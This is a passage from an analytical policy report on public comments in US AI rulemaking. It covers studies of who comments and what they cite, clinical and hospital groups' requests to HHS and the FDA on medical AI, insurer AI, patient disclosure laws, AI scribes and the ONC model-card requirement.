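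The researchers also had a language model judge whether each commenter was a specialist. About 30% of all comments showed specialised knowledge, such as detailed discussion of a provision or statute, compared with nearly one in ten comments from individuals. These figures can't both describe the whole collection, because individuals wrote more than 90% of it, so the 30% presumably comes from a more balanced sample. Still, one in ten is a large number of knowledgeable individuals, and some of them must be practitioners.

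The groups write about different concerns. The table shows the percentage of each group's claims that were mainly about each concern, leaving out several smaller categories.

| Who commented | Economic costs and jobs | Safety | Public health | Environment | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Labour unions | 30.4 | 38.9 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Expert organisations | 25.2 | 2.1 | 29.1 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
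| Individuals | 7.1 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 34.8 | 4.7 |

If employers comment and their staff do not, a regulator will hear a lot about cost and little about safety. Some of the difference between employers' and unions' concerns arises because unions comment on different rules, such as those on workplace hazards. To check this, Spangher and colleagues compared groups that had commented on the same proposal. On a measure where zero means an identical mix of concerns, the groups differed by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.42 when they commented on different proposals. A good part of the gap therefore remains when the subject is the same.

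AI tools may increase any advantage that employers and vendors have over workers in rulemaking. At least seven federal agencies report using such tools to help analyse comments. In one test, researchers asked several language models to write comments on proposed rules, and most of the models agreed with unions least often and with government or industry most often. About three-quarters of unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and writing comments is a different task from summarising them, so the results only give agencies a reason to check their tools.

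### What commenters cite

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of AI dockets, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. They removed duplicates, supplementary attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every citation and compared how much different kinds of commenters cited in comments of the same length.

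A typical comment from a business had about four citations, compared with nearly seven from a trade group and more than nine from a university or civil society group. The first three columns of figures below are ratios to business comments.

| Who commented | All citations | Legal sources | Research articles | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.6% |
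| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 (could be chance) | 1.6% |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 13.7% |
| Universities | 2.4 | 1.2 (could be chance) | about 8 | 40.3% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 2.8 (could be chance) | 5.6 | 15.6% |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | not reported |

Tran and colleagues tested the theory of information capture, in which well-funded companies gain control of a rule by flooding the regulator with technical material. They found little support for it in the comments alone, since businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that vendors dominate, but a company can rely on its own unpublished data or explain its position in a meeting without citing anything.

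Trade groups' heavy use of legal sources suggests that companies describe their products and leave the legal arguments to their associations. Agencies have to take these arguments seriously because they could later succeed in court.

Only seven of the 443 works that trade groups cited were their own research. They publish little research, so the low rate probably doesn't mean they avoid citing themselves. The count also includes only work by the commenter's own organisation, so a device makers' association that cited a member company's study would appear to be citing independent evidence. When links to the commenter's own website are included, trade groups were about as likely as companies to cite themselves.

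Just 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citation, and civil society organisations were the largest group among them.

The study has some weaknesses. One of its statistical models covers 26 dockets instead of 40. More important for practitioners, the two-page minimum removed 10,452 comments, 8,327 of them from individuals. It would have excluded a nurse's one-page account of a faulty alert, although that might be the most independent comment in the docket.

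### Who has financial ties to industry

In April 2019 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical AI that changes after approval. *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework* (Smith, Abhari and colleagues, 2020) examined 125 comments for financial ties. Industry sent 64 of the comments, while health professionals and their associations sent 12.

The researchers searched for each commenter's links to industry. For academics, they checked web pages and recent publications. For health professionals, they also checked the federal database of payments from drug and device companies. They found ties for 79 commenters (63%), ruled them out for ten (8%) and could not tell for the other 36. No commenter outside industry had disclosed a tie.

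Industry itself makes up most of the 63%. Of the 15 other commenters with ties, five were associations with company members, which the researchers automatically counted as having ties. Two of the ten without ties were federal bodies, which the researchers assumed had none. That leaves 54 academics, health professionals and others. The status of 36 of them was unclear. Of the other 18, ten had ties and eight had none, which is a majority, but of a small group. The ties also varied widely, because any kind of payment counted.

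Smith and colleagues' study shows that an FDA official reading these letters could not have known which commenters had received the money. It also found that 86% of the comments cited no scientific literature. The researchers did not record what the commenters asked for, so the study cannot show whether the money influenced anyone.

### What the counts leave out

Neither of the 2026 studies has a separate class for professional associations. Tran and colleagues put company associations and coalitions in one class and do not explain where a medical society or a nurses' union belongs. If the AMA and a vendors' association share a class, the class average describes neither. Spangher and colleagues have a separate class for unions, but professional associations could fall under either industry or expert organisations. Smith and colleagues have a healthcare class, which mixes individual professionals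 with their associations.

Citations also don't show what a commenter is asking for. A hospital association and a patients' group could cite the same study of a faulty sepsis alert, one to argue for stricter testing and the other for compensation. It also matters who paid for the cited study, and researchers can trace that. *Funding of evidence included within public comments* did so for Medicare coverage decisions unrelated to AI, checking whether the makers of the devices in question had funded the cited studies or their authors.

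Most lobbying never appears in public comment records. Epic emailed its customers after the comment period had closed, while the White House budget office was reviewing the rule, the last step before publication. Officials there had held 12 meetings since November on that rule and a related one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Colorado's working group also met in private.

Even inside a docket, coordination is hard to see. Tran and colleagues removed nearly identical comments, which catches copied form letters. But if a vendor persuaded 66 hospitals to make the same points in their own words, which takes very little effort with language models, all 66 would count as independent comments.

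### How to code a letter by the four targets

A researcher could learn more by recording what each letter asks for and whom the request would bind. Four steps would be enough:

1. List the letter's separate requests and ignore the praise and argument around them.
2. For each request, record which of the four targets it concerns (vendors, the commenter's own practice, others' AI, or AI offered to the public).
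3. Record whether the request would add, keep, delay or weaken a duty.
4. Apply the test for oversight and convenience, by recording what would happen to a single wrong output if the regulator agreed.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) is an example of the result. Crenshaw wrote the letter to Colorado's attorney general for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind. The table classifies some of the letter's main requests, and the classifications are an interpretation.

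| Request | Whom it concerns | Effect on duties | What happens to a wrong AI-assisted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the duties at least a year after the final rules, or give firms a grace period | Members' own practice and vendors | Delay | Nobody has to answer for it under the rules in the meantime |
| At minimum, phase the duties in, with the weightiest first, such as human review | Members' own practice and vendors | Partial delay | The affected person can get a human review early on |
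| Otherwise, write lenient enforcement into the rule and let firms correct violations first | Members' own practice and vendors | Weaken | The firm has to correct it but pays no penalty for an isolated error |
| Narrow the presumption that AI materially influenced a decision | Members' own practice and vendors | Weaken | It is more likely to fall outside the law |
| Publish an estimate of compliance costs | The regulator | None directly | No direct effect |

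As one would expect from a business federation, nearly everything here would reduce the members' own duties, and only the phased start gives any priority to oversight. The Chamber also cannot represent professional users, because its members include both companies that sell AI and companies that use it. The coding therefore puts vendors' duties and users' duties in the same row. A hospital association could ask for strict duties on vendors and light ones on hospitals, and its letter would show a very different pattern.

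A researcher could compare the rival views of professional influence by coding a few hundred comment letters. If users mainly want better rules, they should accept duties on their own practice in some of their letters. If they mainly want convenience, they should ask to shift duties from themselves to vendors. If they mainly want protection from competition, they should focus on AI offered to the public. If employers and vendors are in charge, practitioners' requests should closely match those of their employers and suppliers, even where their interests differ.

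The work would not be very difficult. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to split comments into 13.6 million claims, and human checkers accepted about 95% of the labels they reviewed across the project. The checkers saw each label before judging it, which probably raised that figure. Coders would need some knowledge of the sector to decide whose duties a request would change, so a second person should code a sample independently.

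### Whether associations speak for their members

Professional associations vary in how much say their members have. State and specialty societies send delegates to the AMA, who vote on resolutions that set its policy on matters such as whether AI may practise medicine. A policy that delegates have debated has a better claim to represent doctors than a letter that staff wrote to meet a 60-day deadline. But delegates are doctors with an interest in medical politics, and most US doctors do not belong to the AMA.

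Members can also have opposite interests in the same rule, as employed doctors and practice owners do when it puts a duty on deployers. The positions that California's dentists' and radiologists' associations took on AB 1979, the bill on clinicians' judgement, don't show how many members disagreed. Surveys can help. The AMA's lobbying on AI broadly matches physicians' answers to the AMA's own surveys, but a survey by an outside body would be better evidence.

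Unions have a clearer mandate on some issues because members elect their leaders and work under the contracts those leaders negotiate. They also have their own interests, such as the number of jobs in the bargaining unit.

Studies of comments have hardly examined the money that associations receive from vendors. Smith and colleagues counted an association as tied if anyone who signed its comment had ties or, when nobody had signed, if at least half its board members did. An association that received most of its income from software companies could therefore be counted as having no ties. When the researchers found no tie for an association, they recorded that it had none, whereas they could record an individual's ties as unknown.

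Associations can also receive income from companies in less obvious ways. The AMA earns far more from royalties, including licences for its billing codes, than from members' dues, and makers of health software are among the companies that need those licences. It has still asked for more oversight of AI vendors, which is evidence against the simple idea that such income keeps associations silent. Subtler influence would be harder to find, because it would consist of requests that an association never made. The same question about influence arises for teachers, whose largest AI training programme receives funding from AI companies.

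Smith and colleagues recommended that the FDA request a statement of interests with each comment. For an association, a useful statement would include the share of its income from companies the rule would affect, the body that approved its position, and the name of anyone outside the association who helped draft the comment. An agency could also ask hospitals who helped draft their letters, to learn which ones began as emails from vendors.

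## What clinicians and hospitals have asked regulators to do

On the convenience view, clinicians and hospitals will ask regulators to put duties on everyone except themselves. We can check this against two federal dockets from 2026. In one, the US health department (HHS) asked how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. In the other, the FDA asked how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images.

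### The health department's request

HHS (2025) published its request on December 23, 2025, and took comments until February 23, 2026. The wording favoured adoption, so a group that wanted less AI had to dispute the request's premise. HHS received more than 7,300 comments, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiology groups to Trump administration*. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, which dates the request to January, counted nearly 500 when comments closed. Both figures could be right if HHS posted most of the comments later.

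At an online event on June 25, transcribed in HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), HHS official Arman Sharma named three needs raised in the comments: coordination between agencies, practical help with implementing and governing AI, and better ways to judge the quality of clinical tools. He did not say which kinds of commenter had raised each one. HHS could provide all three without imposing duties on developers, hospitals or doctors.

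The national coordinator for health IT, Thomas Keane, said the event would cover regulation and research. That left out payment, which the department had also asked about and which was a major subject of the letters.

### Requests sorted by target

The table below covers eight kinds of clinical organisation. The AMA represents doctors in general, and the American Academy of Family Physicians (2026) represents family doctors. The Medical Group Management Association (MGMA, 2026) represents the people who run medical practices. AMIA (2026) represents specialists in health data and software, and AAMC (2026) represents medical schools and teaching hospitals. The cardiologists' row combines the American College of Cardiology (ACC) with the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions (SCAI). The radiologists' row draws on a 2020 letter to the FDA from the American College of Radiology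 and the Radiological Society of North America, and on an accreditation programme the college launched in 2024. The hospitals' row draws mainly on the American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025), an October 2025 letter to the White House science office.

Two business groups that wrote to the FDA serve as a contrast. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wrote *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), represents companies of every kind, including device makers and hospital systems. ATA Action lobbies for the telehealth industry, and Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) summarises its letter. A dash means no known request.

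| Organisation | Vendors | Its members' own practice | Others' AI, mainly insurers' | AI in place of a professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | More oversight of AI tools, disclosures by records vendors | Less liability for AI errors | Physician review of denials | No chatbots posing as clinicians, no physician's licence for AI |
| American Academy of Family Physicians | Security duties, a national registry, monitoring of tools that are not devices | Training, and liability shared with developers | Less variation in insurers' approval rules | More research on AI that patients use themselves |
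| Cardiology societies | Recognised standards for validating AI | ACC: the clinician stays responsible. SCAI: clearer responsibility | – | No autonomous AI for now |
| Radiology societies | More testing and surveillance | Voluntary accreditation | – | No autonomous reading of scans without stronger safeguards |
| MGMA | Continued disclosure about AI tools, common data standards | "Lightweight" governance, protection from liability | Disclosure by insurers | – |
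| AMIA | Testing before and after release, in proportion to risk | Help with training and governance | – | Clearer limits on consumer tools used in care |
| AAMC | A share of the fault when AI does harm | A share of the fault, more payment | – | – |
| American Hospital Association | The same privacy duties as hospitals, voluntary testing standards | Voluntary cybersecurity rules, fewer breach reports | A clinician's review of every recommended denial | – |
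| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | A refined risk framework, no FDA rules for software outside the legal definition of a device | Rules that suit clinical workflow | – | – |
| ATA Action | Accountability for manufacturers, room to experiment | – | – | – |

Every clinical group asked regulators to place duties on vendors, while most requests about members' own practice would bring members help, money or relief from a duty. This roughly fits the convenience view. But a duty on vendors can be both convenient for doctors and the best way to prevent errors, so the column totals are weak evidence for that view.

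Leaders of the American Academy of Family Physicians made the most detailed requests. They asked HHS to make developers primarily responsible for securing AI systems against attack, and to consider a national registry with standardised performance information on each clinical tool. They also wanted a label for AI tools, similar to a drug label, that would appear inside the patient's record. They argued that deregulation shifts the work of checking AI to buyers, and that small rural practices are the least able to do it. That argument is sound for facts that are the same everywhere, such as what data a model was trained on, because the vendor can publish them once and thousands of practices don't have to find them out.

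It is weaker for facts that differ from one clinic to the next. MGMA itself told HHS that a tool's effectiveness depends heavily on where people use it and how well they are trained. Epic's sepsis alert, for example, did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients. Someone at each site still has to check how the tool performs there, and many sites have nobody to do so. In MGMA's January 2026 poll of 328 medical group leaders, 20% had AI governance structures or formal policies, 22% were developing them and 56% had none.

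MGMA asked HHS to support "lightweight" governance in practices but did not ask it to require any. Small practices have less money and fewer staff, and the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), a federal office that speaks for small businesses, also told HHS that they face significant barriers. But MGMA could have proposed requiring each practice to keep a list of its AI tools and name someone to receive error reports, which would cost little.

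To its credit, MGMA volunteered figures that weaken the case for AI. In a 2025 poll, 39% of practices that used AI said it had reduced staff workload, and 44% said it had not. MGMA would have had little reason to include these figures if it only wanted HHS to clear the way for time-saving tools.

### The hospitals' letter

The American Hospital Association's October 2025 letter is the clearest evidence for the convenience view. The association asked that AI vendors holding patients' health information meet the same privacy and security standards as hospitals, including vendors not now covered by HIPAA, the federal privacy law. In the same letter, it asked the administration to loosen those standards for hospitals. It wanted a proposed set of cybersecurity requirements to become voluntary and hospitals to stop having to report breaches that affect fewer than 500 people. It also wanted Congress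 to override state privacy laws that go further than HIPAA, and to remove the remaining special rules on addiction treatment records.

One of the proposed rules would have made hospitals restore their systems within 72 hours of an attack. In its letter, the association argued that this was not technically feasible and could push hospitals to reconnect before they had found the intruder. It also pointed out that most of the leaked records came from organisations other than hospitals. Breaches affected 27 million people in 2020 and 259 million in 2024, and much of the 2024 total came from one attack on Change Healthcare, a payments company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. These are reasonable objections to the 72-hour deadline, but they don't explain why small breaches should go unreported. A regulator could learn from a run of small breaches at different hospitals that one AI vendor's software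 was leaking data.

The association supported testing standards before and after release but described them as voluntary, although hospitals acting only for their own convenience would also be expected to demand strict testing of vendors. It had also told the FDA, according to the trade magazine 24x7, that new monitoring standards should cover only AI that counts as a medical device, and not the decision-support and administrative software that Congress excluded from that definition.

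Family doctors asked for guidelines on monitoring AI that is not a medical device, while hospitals asked the FDA to leave such software out of its monitoring standards. One possible reason is that large hospitals are also developers. AAMC told HHS that teaching hospitals face a crowded market of expensive, narrow tools and that some try to build their own, so a strict duty on developers would fall on those hospitals too. Hospitals may also worry that vendors would pass on the cost of testing. Another reason may be that family doctors who buy all their tools ready-made have less to lose from strict rules for developers.

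In February, the American Hospital Association (2026) repeated most of the earlier themes in comments to HHS. According to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026), it also asked for formal ways for providers to give HHS their views as liability questions develop, and linked those questions to monitoring after release and to the transparency rules for certified records software. Hospitals therefore want some oversight of non-device tools, but through HHS's certification rules rather than the FDA's monitoring.

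### Payment

Nearly every group also asked for money. AAMC asked Medicare to extend to outpatient care the extra payments that hospitals can get for new inpatient technology. Medical practices wanted grants and payment for AI's running costs. These requests are hard to classify as seeking either oversight or convenience, because payment can spread a good tool or a bad one. AMIA came closest to combining the two, asking for pilot programmes first and for payment that rewards demonstrated value rather than adoption for its own sake.

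Doctors describe AI differently when the subject is pay. Family doctors told HHS that AI note-taking was showing great promise for giving them more time with patients. SCAI, whose members open blocked heart arteries, told HHS that AI creates new interpretive work for physicians without eliminating existing work. It objected to an "efficiency adjustment" in Medicare's 2026 fee schedule, which it said assumed that AI replaces professional effort. The adjustment cuts the value assigned to the physician's own work by 2.5% for most services not billed by time. That work is only one part of each fee, so the fee itself falls by less. Both statements may be true, since one is about paperwork and the other about reading scans, but an agency that receives both should ask for timed measurements to support each.

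The device makers' association, AdvaMed (2026), also answered the HHS request. Its 2025 AI policy roadmap had called for Medicare to pay for AI devices more reliably and for the FDA to remain the lead regulator of their safety. The makers and users of these devices want much the same thing on payment. One difference is that the cardiologists' association, the ACC, also wanted public funding for studies comparing AI with other methods, according to the Cardiovascular Business article. The article adds that two AI tools for analysing heart scans won permanent billing codes after their makers had paid for clinical studies.

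### Requests that do not fit the pattern

Some organisations accepted or asked for duties on their own members. The ACC told HHS that AI should for now be a tool, "with the clinician as the responsible entity". This would add little to cardiologists' duties, because the law already holds them responsible, and it supports their claim to stay in charge. AAMC wanted states to consider dividing fault among developers, records companies and providers, as aviation law does when automation fails. The hospitals it represents would still bear some of the fault.

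Radiologists have gone furthest in regulating themselves. Under the American College of Radiology's programme, a department that wants recognition must set up a governance group, keep an inventory of its algorithms, test them on its own patients and monitor how they perform. A vendor cannot do this local checking. But the programme is voluntary, so the departments that most need it can stay out. Departments can also use the recognition to attract patients.

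The same profession has strongly opposed AI that works alone. In their 2020 letter, the two radiology societies told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and surveillance. The societies cited safety, but radiologists would also lose the most work to such AI. Better evidence could satisfy their objection as worded, unlike the AMA's position that AI can never hold a physician's licence.

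The family doctors' letter also goes against the protection view. They asked HHS to fund research on AI that patients use directly to manage their own health and get care more easily. Doctors' groups more often insist, like the AMA, on the term "augmented intelligence", as the Texas Medical Association does in *Keep AI in Health Care Physician-Centered, TMA Cautions Feds*.

HHS was meanwhile funding autonomous AI, although the ACC had told it that the US health system lacked the infrastructure for it. At the department's June event, Haider Warraich, a cardiologist at its research agency ARPA-H, described a programme to build software for heart-failure patients that can "do everything a clinician can over the phone", including diagnosing and prescribing. Warraich said that almost half of US counties have no cardiologist. The programme will also fund a separate system to supervise the software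 and will test both in randomised trials. The supervision and trials partly address the ACC's concern about safety, but not its preference for keeping a clinician responsible.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA invited device makers, clinicians, researchers and the public to answer its 26 questions by October 19.

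The paper sorts devices along two axes. One is how much the software does on its own, which has four levels:

1. It gives information without recommending an action.
2. It directs someone to act.
3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on both axes, and software that adjusts a patient's insulin without human approval would rank high on both. The higher a device ranks, the more evidence the FDA might want.

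Before release, the developer would test the software on standard sets of questions and cases, then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, such as a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on real patients but nobody acts on its output. The FDA says the training and evaluation of physicians inspired this approach. In February SCAI had argued to HHS that AI should have to show its competence as every licensed professional does, through examination, supervised training and continuing certification. The close resemblance is weak evidence that SCAI influenced the FDA, because researchers had proposed treating clinical AI like a trainee doctor before SCAI wrote its letter.

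The FDA is also considering accepting less certainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Hospitals had proposed a similar trade to the agency months earlier, in which manufacturers could submit detailed monitoring plans and get a simpler route to clearance, according to 24x7. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed such a trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal power to impose its monitoring ideas.

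Vendors' and users' interests conflict most directly over monitoring. One method the FDA suggests is for clinicians to review a sample of the software's outputs, which takes time. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the agency that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because their makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If the FDA agreed, responsibility for a wrong output would fall to someone who could fix the model, as good oversight requires. But a vendor can't see that a patient never had an operation mentioned in a summary. Only the staff can see that, and they will report it only if they have time. A rule that made vendors pay for clinicians' reviews would address both the vendors' inability to see such errors and the staff's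 lack of time to report them.

Pennic reports that the telehealth group ATA Action, like doctors, asked regulators to hold manufacturers accountable. It also asked for "sandboxes", in which regulators relax some rules for a supervised trial, and change-control plans, which let a manufacturer make updates that the FDA has approved in advance. The telehealth industry both buys and sells AI, so it would benefit from clear responsibility and quick updates.

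The paper would also treat patients and clinicians differently. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), software that patients use directly may need tighter controls, because people without medical training are less likely to recognise a mistake. Doctors' groups have reason to welcome this, since it puts the heavier burden on products that compete with doctors. The reasoning is plausible, but experiments on wrong advice suggest that clinicians miss more mistakes than it assumes.

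The docket drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device companies all took part. The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk that protects patients and supports innovation. Almost every commenter could endorse that position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes but asked the FDA to refine them. In July, a month before the paper appeared, the Chamber had held a roundtable on AI in health care for more than fifty leaders, including officials from the FDA and HHS. Few practising nurses or doctors get to discuss a rule that way with the officials who write it. The FDA hasn't yet proposed anything, so it isn't possible to tell whose advice it took.

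### Insurers' AI

Doctors and hospitals are most united about software that health insurers use, rather than software they use themselves. Insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and some now use AI to process the requests. The American Hospital Association told the White House that insurers eventually pay 70% of the claims they first deny. It asked that a clinician with relevant training independently review any recommendation to deny care, whether or not AI produced it. MGMA asked HHS to make insurers disclose how they use AI.

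The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored SB 1120, a state law on health insurers' use of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and leaves that decision to a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue. An insurer's software must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups. The insurer must also review the tool's results periodically and let regulators inspect the tool.

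SB 1120 does well on the test for oversight, because someone with the power to stop a wrong denial is more likely to see it. But California law had already reserved such denials for qualified professionals, so the inspection and review duties may matter more than the ban. Human review on its own can be a formality. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that licensed physicians at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 denials over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

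SB 1120 also leaves out many patients. Most Americans with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law keeps states from regulating those plans as insurance.

In June 2023, the AMA adopted a policy that insurers using AI should follow clinical criteria and have reviews done by physicians and other professionals who know the service in question and have no incentive to deny care. Its broader June 2026 principle, that AI should assist and not decide, would leave denials to people if applied to insurers. Some insurers say they agree. Healthcare Innovation reports that the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents non-profit insurers, asked HHS to require human review of denials, explanations for patients and providers, and monitoring for errors and bias.

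HHS has its own stake in this issue. In January 2026 its Medicare agency began WISeR, a six-state pilot in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should approve certain treatments. The companies earn a share of the savings. A clinician must still review any refusal, but this arrangement gives the companies the kind of incentive to deny care that the AMA warns against in its policy.

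Doctors and hospitals are less interested in oversight of AI that benefits them. They lose money when a claim is wrongly denied, and the patient may be hurt, but they gain money from an inflated claim at the expense of insurers and taxpayers. AAMC told HHS that AI already suggests billing codes from clinical notes and helps hospitals challenge denials. Neither AAMC nor the hospital association asked for a clinician to review every AI-suggested billing code. Requiring human review only for denials would be partly a bargaining position, though patients do have more to lose from a refused operation than from an inflated bill.

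### Telling patients about AI

Disclosure rules test whether clinicians will accept duties on their own practice. California's AB 3030, also in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Letters and emails must show the notice at the start, online chats must display it throughout, and voice recordings must include it at the beginning and the end. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

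The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, so a clinic can either check a message or label it. If clinicians review carefully, the exemption improves oversight, because catching an error is better than sending it with a warning. But the law doesn't define a review, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment sent many faulty AI drafts unchanged. Under AB 3030, those messages would reach patients with no notice, and a patient who might have questioned a machine's answer would assume that the doctor had written it.

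A clinic has a commercial reason to prefer the exemption. In a survey experiment that Duke University researchers published in 2025, people rated messages slightly lower when told that AI had written them. A clinic can avoid this effect entirely if a clinician opens the draft and sends it.

A 2025 Texas law, S.B. 1188, is stricter. Practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis must review the records it creates and must also tell patients that they use AI, even if they have done the review.

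None of the clinical groups made disclosure to patients a priority in the HHS docket, and physicians also ranked it low in the AMA's survey. AMIA's letter lists the use of AI without patients' meaningful awareness or consent among patients' worries, and it lists clinicians' having to answer patients' questions about AI among the hurdles to adoption.

### AI note-writers

AI scribes are the hardest case because clinicians want to keep them more than any other AI tool. The main legal questions are whether the patient must agree to the recording and whether the software counts as a medical device.

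About a dozen US states, including California and Washington, require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. In the others, one participant's agreement is enough, so a doctor may record without asking the patient. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego, alleging that its staff had recorded visits with Abridge's AI scribe without consent and that the scribe's notes falsely stated that he had agreed.

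Australian doctors' leaders accept that doctors must get a patient's consent before using an AI scribe. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners tells its members to do so and to check the note afterwards. The national practitioner regulator, Ahpra, gives similar advice and warns that recording without consent can be a crime in some states. The college was partly repeating the law, so its advice is better evidence that doctors accept this duty than that they want new rules. But the college could have lobbied to exempt medical recordings, and it chose instead to teach its members how to comply.

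England puts more of the burden on vendors and deployers. NHS England's April 2025 guidance says that a scribe which uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to count as a medical device. US regulators are less strict about scribes that only document a visit. The NHS's clinical safety standard also requires an organisation that introduces such software to assess its risks and have a registered clinician sign off the assessment, which is a heavy task for a small general practice. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called in its 2024 principles on AI for robust assessment of safety and efficacy in clinical settings, so it supports at least the aim of these rules.

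In the United States, the two positions on non-device software would treat AI scribes differently. If the FDA follows the American Hospital Association, its monitoring standards won't apply to a scribe that only documents the visit. If HHS follows the American Academy of Family Physicians, a scribe could come under new guidelines for monitoring AI that is not a device but affects many patients. The academy asked for these guidelines in the same letter in which it praised scribes.

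Asking patients for consent to record gives them some control over privacy but does little to catch errors in the note. The software can still write that the left knee hurts when it was the right. Showing the patient the note would help, and keeping the recording for a while would help more. Doctors' groups have been willing to accept a duty to ask permission, but they have resisted access to the recording, at least in the Washington State case.

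## The federal requirement for AI model cards: what users asked for and what they got

Several of the clinical groups that wrote to the US health department (HHS) in early 2026 wanted vendors to disclose more about their AI tools. A federal rule already required some vendors to disclose information, but HHS had just proposed to scrap that requirement. The department published its reasons in December 2025, took comments until the end of February 2026 and announced its decision that October, so readers can compare what each group wanted with what it got.

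### What the 2023 rule required

The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health-records software. Software companies don't have to seek certification, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare payment programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had certified software, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal to drop the disclosures, which the office issued under its name at the time, ASTP/ONC. ONC can therefore reach almost every hospital through the company that supplies the hospital's software.

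ONC (2024) published the final rule, HTI-1, in January 2024. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the company would maintain it. ONC calls these facts "source attributes", and together they make up a model card. Users could edit the cards, so a hospital could add the results of its own tests. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that companies also had to manage the risks of their tools and keep their risk management and cards up to date.

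HTI-1 set no minimum standard of accuracy, so a vendor could still sell a poor model if the card described it honestly. The duty to fill in a card covered only tools that the records company itself supplied, so a hospital that connected another company's model to its records might get no card.

ONC expected the cards to work mainly by letting hospitals compare tools and buy more accurate ones. It estimated that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. One reason to doubt the estimate is that Epic's first sepsis alert was replaced slowly, years after the University of Michigan published the alert's poor results.

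### Why ONC wanted to drop the cards

ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, on December 29, 2025. It would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven others. One of the revisions would have removed the model cards and the duty to manage risks.

ONC argued that nobody seemed to be using the cards. They had been available since the beginning of 2025, but ONC said it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited one. It also had no such evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test an algorithm on local patients.

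ONC's evidence does not show that nobody read the cards. A purchasing committee that rejects a tool after reading its card has no reason to announce it. The cards appear in the records companies' software, so the companies may be able to count how often users open them, but ONC cited no such count. ONC cited an April 2025 letter from the Electronic Health Record Association, the software makers' trade association, for the claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. When the association sent the letter, companies had been supplying the cards for only about 15 weeks.

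ONC had better evidence for some of its other proposals. It wanted to drop a criterion on merging medication lists from different providers because the feature was already widely used, and it cited vendors' reports for 2024. According to those reports, Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. The reports covered the year before the cards arrived. In June 2025 ONC relaxed its enforcement of the testing programme that produced the reports, which may be one reason it had no similar figures for the cards.

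ONC also said that the savings it had predicted in HTI-1 were not appearing. ONC may turn out to be right, but it was judging a ten-year estimate after less than one year, and hospitals rarely replace clinical software that fast.

The software makers had a stronger argument about fairness. HTI-1 put strict duties on companies that make certified records software but not on the many other companies that sell health AI. The software makers' association called this "simply unacceptable", and ONC agreed that it lacked the power to treat similar products alike. The complaint was reasonable, but extending the duties to every company would have resolved it just as removing them would, and ONC only had the power to remove them. The national registry that family doctors proposed would have been one way to extend them.

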